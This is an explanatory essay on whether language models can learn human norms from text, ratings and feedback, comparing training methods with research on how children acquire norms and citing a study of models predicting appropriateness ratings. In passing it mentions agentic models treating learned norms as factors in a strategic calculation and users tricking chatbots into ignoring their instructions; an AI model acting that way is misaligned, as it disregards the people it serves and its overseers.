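# Whether language models can learn human values from human data, and what human evolution suggests

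## What norms and values are, and where a model could learn them

Learning values from human data means training an artificial system to acquire human norms and values from records of what people write, choose and approve of, instead of having programmers write the rules by hand. The idea is older than language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Language models have made the approach routine, because their training text contains a great deal of writing about how to behave. People also learn most of their norms from other people, but they start with bodies and drives shaped by natural selection. How closely the two kinds of learning resemble each other is disputed, partly because the word "values" is used for several different things.

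### Four things in a queue

People waiting for cinema tickets usually stand in the order they arrived, which is a fact about what people do that a camera could record. Most of them also disapprove when a stranger cuts in, which is a fact about their attitudes. Each of them also cares about something, such as seeing the film, being treated fairly or avoiding a scene. Whether the queue ought to let through a man whose child has fallen ill inside is a question about what is right, and counting how many people would say yes doesn't settle it.

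People's behavior can be a poor guide to their norms. The psychologist Stanley Milgram sent assistants to push into 129 queues in New York, at betting shops, railway stations and elsewhere. They were to ask neutrally to get in, step between the third and fourth person, and leave after a minute or when someone objected. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, people physically ejected the intruder on 10% of occasions, and anyone reacted at all, even with a dirty look, on only about half. An observer who took silence for consent would conclude that half of those queues had no rule against pushing in. Milgram instead explained the silence by pointing out that a person who challenges an intruder may lose their own place, and that a queue that fights over every intrusion stops moving.

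People are bolder when asked to imagine the scene. In *Neural architecture of social punishment*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had participants picture themselves in a line of six for film tickets and rate how likely they would be to stop an intruder. The number of people wronged affected the ratings slightly more than the participant's own position did. Each step up in that number raised the chance of the highest rating by 12%, and each step towards the back of the line raised it by 10%. The Psychologist reported surveys in which U2 fans said that someone barging in behind them would upset them as much as someone barging in ahead. The disapproval is therefore not simply annoyance at lost time, though it may still be partly self-interested, as the researchers allowed, because any threat to an established queue might end in chaos for everyone in it.

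Why strangers keep this order is a puzzle, because the usual explanation of informal rules relies on close-knit groups whose members can punish one another later. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) argues that people tend to be strong reciprocators: they cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who do not, even at some cost to themselves. The article also describes disproportionate sanctions against offenders, which fits poorly with the half of Milgram's queues in which nobody objected.

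### Norms, values and sanctions

A norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is acceptable and which is not, such as "first come, first served". Norms can permit as well as prohibit. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that "one is free to choose what books to read" is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. A value is something an agent cares about, as shown by what the agent would choose, defend or regret losing. Two people with different values can follow the same norm, as when one queues because she thinks it fair and another because he dreads embarrassment. A sanction is any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off, from a frown or silence to exclusion or punishment.

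Normativity means that something counts as correct or incorrect, not just usual or unusual. Pushing into a cinema queue is incorrect even on a day when most people do it, while arriving unusually early is only rare. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, give norms four features. Norms set lasting standards that do not depend on anyone's preference. They move people by giving them reasons, which presupposes that people could act otherwise, so a person can break a norm but not the law of gravity. They apply to anyone in equivalent circumstances, oneself included. And they usually depend on context; for example, hitting someone is fine in a boxing match.

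"Correct" can mean correct by the group's standard, or right all things considered. Suppose the shops in some town serve men before women, and everybody scolds a woman who insists on her turn. She violates the norm, but it would be odd to infer from this that she acts wrongly. Local rules also differ from place to place, and moral reasons do not obviously differ with them. *Cutting in Line*, a mathematical study of queues, starts from the observation that some bank customers get ahead by pleading urgency, while the same conduct is aggressively banned in other queues. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes values, moral judgments and socially enforced norms as three things developers might align a system to, and criticizes researchers in the field for often leaving unclear which one they mean.

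A norm can exist even if few people like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, under which people prefer to conform provided they believe that enough others in the group conform, and that enough others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't. They don't have to approve of the rule themselves, so a whole group can keep a rule that every member would privately be glad to drop, as long as each mistakes the others' compliance for support. Psychologists call such mistakes about what others think pluralistic ignorance. In a survey that Robyn Dawes reported in 1972, every landlord interviewed said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. This evidence is only suggestive, because the landlords were describing what they would do,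 and the same encyclopedia entry reviews field studies in which people's attitudes and conduct differed.

Some philosophers would deny that the landlords had a norm at all. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, whose account the entry also gives, say that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group themselves hold attitudes that support the rule, and a significant proportion know this. By that test, the landlords shared only a false belief about a norm. For anyone trying to learn from such people, Bicchieri's definition is the better guide to how they will behave, because their behaviour depends on what they expect of each other, while Brennan's is closer to what they want.

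Scholars also disagree about whether norms depend on sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls behaviour normative when a widely conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges definitions of this kind by citing anthropological work on norms that carry no sanctions, and notes that people often keep a norm when nobody could catch them breaking it. The theory can answer some of these objections, because it holds that repeated encouragement and discouragement become habit. A committed vegetarian, for example, is not tempted by a sale on meat, even when nobody would disapprove of buying it. Sanctions may therefore have formed a norm that no longer depends on them from day to day.

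### How a language model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the sum, over the whole text, of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Each term is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The formula has no term for whether the author was honest, kind or right.

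This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given the opening of an angry letter about a queue-jumper, or of a queue-jumper's boast, it will tend to write more of the same. It has had to learn something about both because both occur in its training text.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. In its simplest form, people write or select good responses to requests, and the model learns to predict them by the same method as before, so it comes to give similar responses.

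To produce ratings, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons. It gives each response a score r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

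Developers can also write principles down, in a "constitution" or a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A model then uses the text to criticise, revise or compare responses, and the results replace some human examples and ratings as training data. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such documents do not specify what a value is or how one value bears on another, so the model has to interpret slogans. They give the example of an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

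*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) finds that RLHF, constitutional methods and their variants share one structure. A human supervisor, or a model standing in for one, judges outputs against a standard and adjusts the parameters to reduce future deviations. The paper calls this alignment by policing. It resembles social sanctions, but a person who is glared at for jumping a queue can ignore the glare and stay the same, whereas training on a low score changes the model itself.

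Two terms from this branch of machine learning apply to people as well as programs. A policy is the rule for what an agent does in each situation. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Always going to the back of the line is a policy, and the reward function behind it might give very low numbers to strangers' anger or unfairness.

### What human data can carry

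Text about conduct is the most plentiful source of norms and the one that most often states rules and explains them. It includes etiquette columns, court judgments, novels and quarrels on internet forums. Researchers have also compiled datasets for teaching norms to models. *Follow the Norm* (2026) cites one of these, a collection of everyday social rules called Social Chemistry 101, as an example of what goes into value alignment. Text can record norms from more places and centuries than any one person could experience. However, it often omits what people find too obvious to write down, and it seldom ranks all the options.

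*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues that in everyday talk people say "this is how we do it around here" but rarely list their second and third choices. Suppose a woman belongs to two communities, one of which ranks three ways of acting a, b, c, while the other ranks them c, b, a. She hears people recommend a and c but never b, so she learns one extreme or the other, even though both communities would prefer b to the other's favourite. Writers sometimes discuss compromises at length, so a large body of text may lose less information about these rankings than a lifetime of casual remarks, but how much less is an empirical question.

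Recorded choices, such as purchases, clicks and journeys, show what people do when something is at stake for them, but values are only one influence on those choices. Edelman and colleagues observe that a person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, and that a log of compulsive scrolling looks like a log of enjoyment. Norms can also be missing from such records. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their catch. A record of their conduct would show almost no sharing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the hunters avoided company because the norm of sharing was still in force and would have required them to share if anyone had been there to see the kill.

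Ratings record what people explicitly approve of, which clicks and purchases do not. But they come from particular raters, judging responses that somebody chose to show them, and a bare comparison includes no reasons. Ratings also suit some norms poorly. Wynn and colleagues note that methods of this kind align a model to individuals, or to sums over individuals, and not to the workings of a group. For example, a survey of the personal preferences of Dawes's landlords would have found unanimous tolerance, but it would have missed each landlord's expectation about the others, which might govern what he did.

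Live reactions, such as a frown, a silence or a withheld invitation, show which norms a particular group enforces now, but each carries very little information. As Wynn and colleagues stress, a sanction rarely indicates which rule the offender broke, and online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring a post without explanation. Reactions are also patchy. In Milgram's study of queue-jumping, PsyBlog reports, objections fell to 5% when two people stood between the intruder and the person being observed. A learner who watched only from that position would see the norm enforced about one time in twenty. Coping with evidence like this takes normative competence, the ability to work out from a group's behaviour and sanctions which norms it enforces, and to act accordingly. Pretraining offers some practice material, since forum archives preserve angry replies, but posts that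 moderators deleted without comment will usually be missing.

### Genes, culture and three questions

People start with more than data. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when their carriers leave more descendants. Its measure of success, inclusive genetic fitness, is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A trait that leads an animal to feed its sister's young can therefore spread even if the animal has fewer young of its own as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines culture as information that individuals and groups transmit through behaviour rather than genes. Culture also accumulates, as when simple sets of norms grow over generations into legal codes. Cultural evolution is the change in what a population believes and does as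 people copy some practices more than others. A practice can spread this way within a single generation, whether or not it is good.

Both processes have produced creatures that follow norms, which is why people look to them for hints about training a model. Any such hint must bear on whether a model can know human norms, whether it should have those norms, or whether it will act on them. To know human norms, a model needs data that contain them and must be able to tell an enforced standard from a habit. But the norms it learns may be bad ones. A model that learned perfectly from the town where shops serve men first would learn to send women to the back of the queue. A model may also know a norm without following it, as an experienced queue-jumper does. *Follow the Norm* warns of a similar problem in models that carry out tasks as agents, where the norms they learned in training may stop constraining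 them and become factors in a strategic calculation.

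## How people learn norms from one another

A child in a society where people queue has to learn that they queue, who may go first, and that pushing in is wrong, not just unusual. Adults state some of this outright. Children learn the rest by being corrected, seeing other children scolded, copying the people around them, and generalising from a few examples. Psychologists have studied each of these ways of learning, and they disagree about how much of the ability to use them is inborn.

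### Instruction, correction and watching

Young children respond to instruction about norms, and not only because they defer to adults. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), 104 children aged three and a half were invited to help set up a tea party. Each child first picked the items they liked best. An adult or another child then recommended different items, either as the conventional ones or as the ones the speaker preferred. Children gave up their own choice more when they heard a norm than when they heard a preference, even when the speaker was another child.

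Adults also teach norms without meaning to. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes them as "leaking" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks about other people. For example, when Western parents talk through a picture book with a child, they mention fairness more often when explaining why to help members of one's own group than when explaining why to help outsiders. Children also learn by doing the talking themselves. Six-year-olds usually fail to draw a lesson about conduct from a story unless they have to explain the story to an adult.

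Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, distinguishes between learning from other people and learning about them. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A child who experimented alone would almost certainly die before finding a safe method, so what she learns depends on what the adults know. A child who notices that people shout at queue-jumpers may only be learning about people, much as she might learn which dogs bark. She can predict the shouting without knowing what people are objecting to. As Heyes admits, the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because the same outburst can both frighten a child and show her what the adult thinks is right.

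Correction works at first through reward and punishment. On Heyes's account, a toddler learns that handing over a toy brings hugs in the same way she learns that reaching brings toys. She can also learn by watching another child hand over a toy and get a hug, because she comes to find the sight of an action attractive or unpleasant after it has accompanied good or bad experiences of her own. Adults remain sensitive to approval and disapproval. In experiments that Heyes reviews, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then heard whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment.

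A child can seldom tell from a scolding alone which rule she broke, and language helps her work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that children who understood normative language better at 18 months enforced norms more at two and a half. Children also feel more positively towards people who respond to a violation than towards people who don't.

### Children who object

A child who follows a rule may only want to stay out of trouble. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on how children come to align with others, therefore gives special weight to objections from children who have nothing at stake. A bystander who corrects someone over an arbitrary convention seems to care about how the group does things. Psychologists test for this by teaching a child a simple game with a made-up name and then having a puppet play it wrong.

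*How to Dax?*, a study of kindergarten children, used two such games, "daxing" and "baffing". In warm-up trials, a puppet made practical mistakes, such as trying to draw with a broken pencil, which presumably gave the children practice in speaking up. The children also rated how much they liked playing with each of the others, using four faces from very sad to very happy. Children's helpful behaviour was related to how well their peers liked them, but their readiness to enforce the rules was not, so there was no sign that small children correct others because it makes them popular.

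By the age of three, many children in these experiments protest, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" or putting the object back where the adult had placed it. Some studies report enforcement at 18 months. In experiments that Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2008, children objected less when the puppet performed the same action in a context where it broke no rule, so they were not objecting simply to the movement.

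Heyes doubts that the youngest children are thinking about norms. People and other animals tend to find familiar things pleasant and unexpected ones unpleasant, so a child who has just seen an adult move an object one way may dislike seeing a puppet move it another way. The child may also have learned that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words" that get other people to change what they are doing. The 2008 control condition counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because the movement was the same in both conditions. It does not refute Heyes's own version, in which familiarity depends on how often the child has seen the behaviour in similar circumstances.

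Researchers disagree about what the speed at which children acquire norms shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children sometimes infer a norm from a single observation, and when left to themselves they invent norms and teach them to others. Some researchers call this "promiscuous normativity" and take it as a sign that humans are built to look for rules. Heyes replies that one adult's action, with no word of approval, is hardly evidence of a group norm, so a child who infers one is using the concept very badly. That seems too harsh, because an adult who deliberately shows a child how to play a game is giving some evidence about how people play it.

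Children do not treat all violations alike. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) showed 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 students a video of a person either destroying someone else's artwork or playing a game wrongly. Pupils widen with arousal, and in every age group pupils responded differently to the two videos. But seeing a picture ruined would upset even someone with no notion of a moral norm, so the difference may reflect sympathy for the victim as much as a distinction between kinds of rules.

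### Copying useless steps

Children also copy actions that are not needed for the goal, which psychologists call over-imitation. If a demonstrator taps a box twice before opening it, many children tap it twice as well. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, over-imitation first appears between 18 months and three years and increases into adulthood. Chimpanzees and orangutans have not shown this tendency, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers now dispute the claim that other animals never over-imitate.

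Copying useless steps is puzzling because, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, infants already imitate selectively and efficiently, while older children and adults reproduce steps that do nothing. If people did this simply because they couldn't see which steps matter, they should grow out of it. Confusion does play some part. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children copied a useless step more when the demonstrator used the same tool for the useful one, as if the tool's usefulness made everything done with it seem useful. However, the two conditions also involved different kinds of useless steps, which might explain the result instead.

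Other results suggest a social motive for copying. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave five tasks to 94 children aged five to eight. The tasks used familiar objects and called for very little causal reasoning, but the children still copied many useless actions, and the older ones copied more. Older children also copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which is consistent with trying to get along with the person in front of them. But they copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which is harder to explain by a wish to please.

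If over-imitation is a way of joining in with people, children should be selective about whom they copy. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) tested this with 89 preschoolers in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. The demonstrator had earlier either wronged someone or responded to the wrong by helping. At first the children copied the useless actions of both equally. They preferred the helper's method only after they knew that the task had more than one solution. This fits the idea that children copy by default and weigh social considerations once they see that they have a choice.

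Stefanie Keupp and others reported in 2016 that children copied useless actions less when copying put them at a disadvantage, which suggests that over-imitation is not automatic. But Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals*, found that children still copied some actions when the disadvantage was considerable. The researchers gave 93 children aged four to six one minute to drop tokens into a transparent tube marked with four lines. Children earned a sticker for each line the tokens reached, up to twelve over three rounds.

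Some of the children first watched the experimenter lay out black and white tokens on the floor in three identical diamond patterns, naming each colour, and only then put them into the tube. This took so long that the experimenter won only one sticker. Others saw the experimenter put the tokens straight into the tube, but so slowly that the experimenter also won only one. The rest saw no demonstration. Children in the first group reproduced the pattern in about half of their rounds, although nothing stopped them from going straight to the tube. They won an average of 5.9 stickers, compared with slightly over 10 in each of the other two groups.

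The disadvantage of copying did reduce how much of the ritual these children copied, from 66% of the demonstrated actions in the first round to 48% in the third. Zhao and colleagues had predicted that copying would hold steady, and they suggest that some children may have thought performing the ritual once was enough. The result is consistent with Keupp's if children weigh the disadvantage of copying an action against how much the action looks like a convention. Laying out patterns looks more like a convention than moving slowly, which looks like dawdling. Most of the children came from well-educated families in one large city, so other children might weigh these factors differently.

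Faithful copying is useful to a species that depends on inherited know-how. A child who left out every step of the manioc recipe whose purpose she could not see would poison herself. The same habit can also pass down a silly rule, an enforced norm whose content makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare, because a child who copies everything doesn't need to tell such rules apart from practices like the recipe.

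### How wide is the rule?

Copying and correction teach a learner about particular cases, but a norm also covers cases the learner has never met. Someone told not to eat crisps in the library has to decide whether the rule is about crisps, food or making a mess. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues treat this as a problem of statistical inference, in which learners compare possible rules by how probable each would make the examples they have heard.

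An invented case shows how this works. Suppose a new pupil is considering two rules for a school library. The narrow rule forbids eating and covers 4 kinds of violation: crisps, fruit, sandwiches and sweets. The wide rule forbids anything that might cause a mess or a disturbance, and covers 12 kinds, including those 4. The pupil then hears the librarian tell people off for crisps, for an apple and for a sandwich. All three examples fit both rules. If each telling-off is equally likely to concern any kind of violation that the real rule covers, the probabilities are:

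- under the narrow rule, (1/4)³ = 1/64;
- under the wide rule, (1/12)³ = 1/1,728.

The examples are therefore 27 times as probable under the narrow rule. If the pupil thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, the narrow one now has a probability of 27/(27 + 1), or about 96%. One example would have raised it to 75%, and two to 90%. The narrow rule gains because three reprimands that were all about food would be quite a coincidence under the wide one. One reprimand for a phone call would eliminate the narrow rule.

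The pupil's conclusion also depends on prior beliefs. If the pupil had started out thinking the wide rule nine times as likely, the odds of 27 to 1 for the narrow rule would shrink to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. How the examples came about matters more, because the absence of phone calls from the list is informative only if a phone call could have appeared on it. If the pupil asks about crisps, an apple and a sandwich, and the librarian answers "not allowed" each time, those answers are certain under both rules. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1 to 1, and the pupil learns nothing about which rule applies.

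Nichols and his colleagues combined models of this type with experiments on people. According to Heyes, they showed that general learning could produce several features of moral thinking that others had thought inborn. One is the tendency to read rules as forbidding acts rather than outcomes. A rule against dropping litter covers fewer cases than a rule against both dropping it and leaving it lying there. If a child hears only examples of people dropping litter, the narrower reading gains support in the same way as the ban on eating did. General learning could also explain why people assume that anything not prohibited is permitted, and why they respond differently to breaches of moral and conventional norms.

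Children could learn these things from examples, but they may not learn them that way. Heyes argues that across the field, models and laboratory experiments establish how a person could learn morality, but only observation of children's everyday lives can establish how children actually learn it. The statistical learning account also assumes that people inherit the concepts of agent, intention and cause, so the learner starts with a good deal of knowledge.

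Real learners also rely on how common a behaviour is, a cruder form of statistical evidence. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 were told that a group commonly listened to one kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with comments like "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviours, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, as more justifiable when they thought those behaviours were more common. In another experiment, adults saw examples of an imaginary hunting tool in different lengths and were told how good each was for hunting. The length they considered normal fell between the average length and the one that was good for hunting.

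Inferring what is correct from what is common is a reasonable rule of thumb, because people mostly do what their neighbours approve of. But it blurs the distinction between the usual and the correct that defines normativity. People know more about human norms than any other learners do, and they evidently learn them without keeping that distinction clear.

### What a child brings to the task

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people are born with mental mechanisms for norms. In their model, an acquisition mechanism detects signs that a norm exists, infers what it requires and passes this information to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when and to whom it applies, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. The norms themselves come from the child's surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia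 of Philosophy, this division between innate mechanisms and learned norms is meant to explain why all known cultures have norms but their content varies greatly.

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich offer an account of how such a mechanism evolved. Once human groups had culturally transmitted norms, a person who quickly learned the local ones could cooperate smoothly and avoid punishment. Natural selection would then have favoured genes that made people good at learning norms. Chudek and Henrich don't suppose that the genes specify the norms. In work with Wanying Zhao, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe neighbouring groups on the same river that cooperate for different purposes. Some cooperate only to fight and fish, while others a little way down the river cooperate only to build houses and hold rituals.

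Heyes agrees that people learn the content of norms, and argues that they also learn much of the mental machinery for dealing with them. She thinks genes give children powerful general abilities to learn and remember, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a heightened sensitivity to social rewards. These help children learn about everything, including norms, and account for toddlers' compliance and protest. Explicit normative thinking comes later, when a child begins to represent what others expect of her and to reason about what they allow or forbid. Children build this capacity from ordinary reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through conversation with people who already have it. Heyes calls it a "cognitive gadget" and compares it to literacy, a specialised skill that came from cultural evolution and is too recent to have evolved genetically.

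The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends nativism, the view that the mind contains a good deal of specialised inborn structure. By "innate" he means only "unlearned". He argues from three signs taken together: natural selection is likely to have produced the capacity, people everywhere have it, and it emerges early despite little opportunity for learning. Heyes answers that societies with similar problems and similar general abilities may have separately arrived at roughly similar solutions, and that an early skill need not be inborn, because infants learn fast.

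Carruthers and Heyes differ less on that last point than they seem to. Carruthers requires little opportunity for learning, and Heyes complains that researchers on norms seldom check whether there was any. A well-known experiment shows why they should. Infants of six to ten months watched a red circle with googly eyes struggle up a slope until a triangle helped it to the top or a square sent it back down. When offered both shapes, the infants tended to reach for the helper, and many took this as evidence of an inborn moral sense. Heyes reports that critics noticed five years later that the circle had bounced attractively at the top. Heyes also reports that only 37% of experiments by other researchers had found the preference.

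### What would settle it

Heyes proposes judging each component of norm psychology by comparing what children can do with what they could have learned from their surroundings. If a skill requires more information than was available to them, genes must account for the rest. Learning is the better explanation when the information is plentiful and the skill varies with it.

Heyes also describes experiments, not yet run when she wrote, for which the two theories predict different results. Before the usual game with the puppet, an experimenter could reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If the protests come from general learning, the children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult, but if the children are applying a rule through a dedicated mechanism, the rewards should make little difference. An experimenter could also make the wrong move as familiar as the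 right one, which should weaken the protests only if they come from general learning.

The evidence is mostly correlational, and it supports her view moderately well for explicit thinking. At about age three, children in China begin to favour people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany begin to do so at about five. In Western samples, children whose parents use many auxiliary verbs such as "must" and "should" also use more of them. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops. These findings aren't decisive, because parents also pass on genes to their children, and a nativist would also expect surroundings to affect how quickly an inborn mechanism acquires content.

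People tend to mistake common behavior for correct behavior, which is a more direct problem for Sripada and Stich. A mechanism built to detect norms should respond to approval and disapproval, and how common a behavior is should not by itself sway adults' considered judgments throughout life. Nativists could reply that in ancestral groups it was safer to see too many norms than too few. Heyes calls this a fudge unless someone can say when the error would have been beneficial and show that people make it in just those conditions.

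One objection to her own theory is that natural selection should have turned such a long-useful skill into an instinct, because individuals who needed less teaching to acquire it would have had an advantage. She replies by citing research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, apparently for genetic reasons, but people seem to learn to fear snakes through the same process as they learn to fear anything else, and they unlearn that fear at the same rate. Genes may therefore have changed what enters the learning process without changing the process itself.

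That pattern does not hold everywhere in nature. Carruthers describes the Saharan desert ant, which keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest as it wanders in search of food, and so can walk straight home. Natural selection can evidently build specialised learning systems, but deciding whether it built one for norms requires evidence about humans.

Both sides accept that children get most of the content of their norms from other people. They disagree about what else a learner needs, which matters for a system that learns from text. If Heyes is right, people acquire even the concept of a rule largely through talk about what one may and may not do, and written language contains a vast amount of such talk. On Sripada and Stich's account, that talk was produced by and for people who already had a mechanism for picking out norms, so a model would need a substitute for it. Even on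 Heyes's account, though, a child who learns to share a toy because it earns a hug already wants the hug before learning to share.

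## What language models learn about norms from text

Pretraining rewards a language model only for accurate prediction, with no equivalent of a social reward such as a hug. The model learns norms this way because people write a great deal about conduct, and what they write depends on the norms they hold.

### Why prediction rewards knowledge of norms

In an invented story, Tom walks past a line of people and hands the clerk his money, and then the woman at the front speaks. A model that has learned only which words often follow "she said" might give an angry remark a probability of 5%. A model that also detects that Tom has pushed in might give it 40%. If her remark is angry, the loss on it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. That is about 3.0 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so it favours the second model.

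If Tom explains that his child has collapsed inside the cinema, the woman will probably relent, but if he explains that he dislikes waiting, she probably won't. To predict both replies well, a model must distinguish the excuses people accept from the ones they reject, and that distinction is part of the norm. Tom is also likely to apologize, while the woman is unlikely to. If he had waved her ahead of him instead, she would probably have thanked him, because he wasn't obliged to do it. Information about who was entitled to go first improves all of these predictions, and similar ones in thousands of other stories, so representing it once takes less capacity than storing the wording of each story.

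Text also helps language models distinguish wrong behaviour from unusual behaviour, which people tend to confuse. In stories, other characters are surprised by someone who turns up three hours early for a film, or tease them, but they blame someone who pushes into a queue. These reactions are a better guide than how often each behaviour appears in text, since people rarely write about orderly queues.

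All this concerns what training rewards and does not establish what any particular model has learned. Words such as "barged" and "sneaked" signal many violations, so a model could recognise many of them from a list of such cues. Prediction also does not favour one side's norms over another's, so at best a base model learns which people object to what. Some norms also leave few traces in writing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* uses "implicit norms" for those that nobody can state as a single standard, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A novelist may write that a man stood too close, but seldom gives the distance.

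### Pattern completion in people

The theory of appropriateness makes the strongest case that learning norms from text resembles the way people learn them. It starts from James March and Johan Olsen's "logic of appropriateness", which holds that people act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. To explain how this works, the theory treats people as having something like a language model in their brains, which takes the answers to the first two questions, along with relevant memories, and produces a likely continuation.

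A woman at a colleague's funeral, for example, recognises the occasion, recalls that she is not family, and sits some way back and keeps her condolences short without weighing the pros and cons of sitting closer. She doesn't need to work out what each mourner is thinking, because she can represent the norm without representing the people who hold it. On this view, a text-trained model has the main ingredient of everyday appropriate behaviour. Programmers can implement the procedure by prompting a language model with the three questions in turn and treating its last answer as an action.

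In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, which probably belong to someone. Researchers then expected to have to write a reward function for such a robot, and nobody knew how to write all of common sense into one. The theory's proponents point out that a language model has already learned that wrappers seldom have owners, and that a user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They expect it to fail by dropping its role, as when a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its instructions, rather than by disregarding side effects. Their account of what models have learned is persuasive, but their prediction about how models fail is less so, because an agent can have the relevant information and not act on it.

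Experiments support several of the observations the theory tries to explain. For instance, people notice norm violations quickly and without trying, and words related to morality stand out to them perceptually. But other accounts predict these findings too. Heyes's toddler, who has learned through reward and punishment to find some actions unpleasant, would also react quickly and without deliberating. The claim that people decide by completing patterns therefore rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* presents its model as useful, not as a description of what humans really are. The model allows for decisions made for any kind of reason, so it is hard to think of a choice that would count against it. The theory also distinguishes "appropriate" from "good", since people once considered slavery appropriate.

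### Predicting what people find appropriate

It is easier to test whether models have learned everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In the United States, 555 people had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models five times to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario, and averaged each model's answers. They then measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the group's average ratings.

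| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it outperformed | Participants it outperformed when its estimates were whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, which aren't necessarily better at this task. GPT-5, released after GPT-4.5, tracked the differences between scenarios slightly better, but its estimates were further from the actual ratings.

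The comparison with people favors the models, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of the raters gave singing on a bus a 3 and the other half gave it a 7. The average would be 5, so every person would be wrong by two points, and a model that answered 5 would be exactly right even though nobody held that view. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but reply that a rating of appropriateness is already a person's estimate of a shared standard, not a private preference. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for praying aloud on a bus, where a rater may know that other people disagree. They suggest asking people to predict the average too, which would settle the question. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that models have learned American norms accurately, but weaker evidence that models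 know those norms better than Americans do.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. People rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0 on average, but all four models rated it below 2, perhaps because "mumbling" usually sounds bad, even though it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. All four overrated kissing at the cinema, which fiction may make seem more acceptable than it is to people sitting nearby. Three greatly underrated reading in church, which the human raters had probably taken to mean reading hymn books and scripture.

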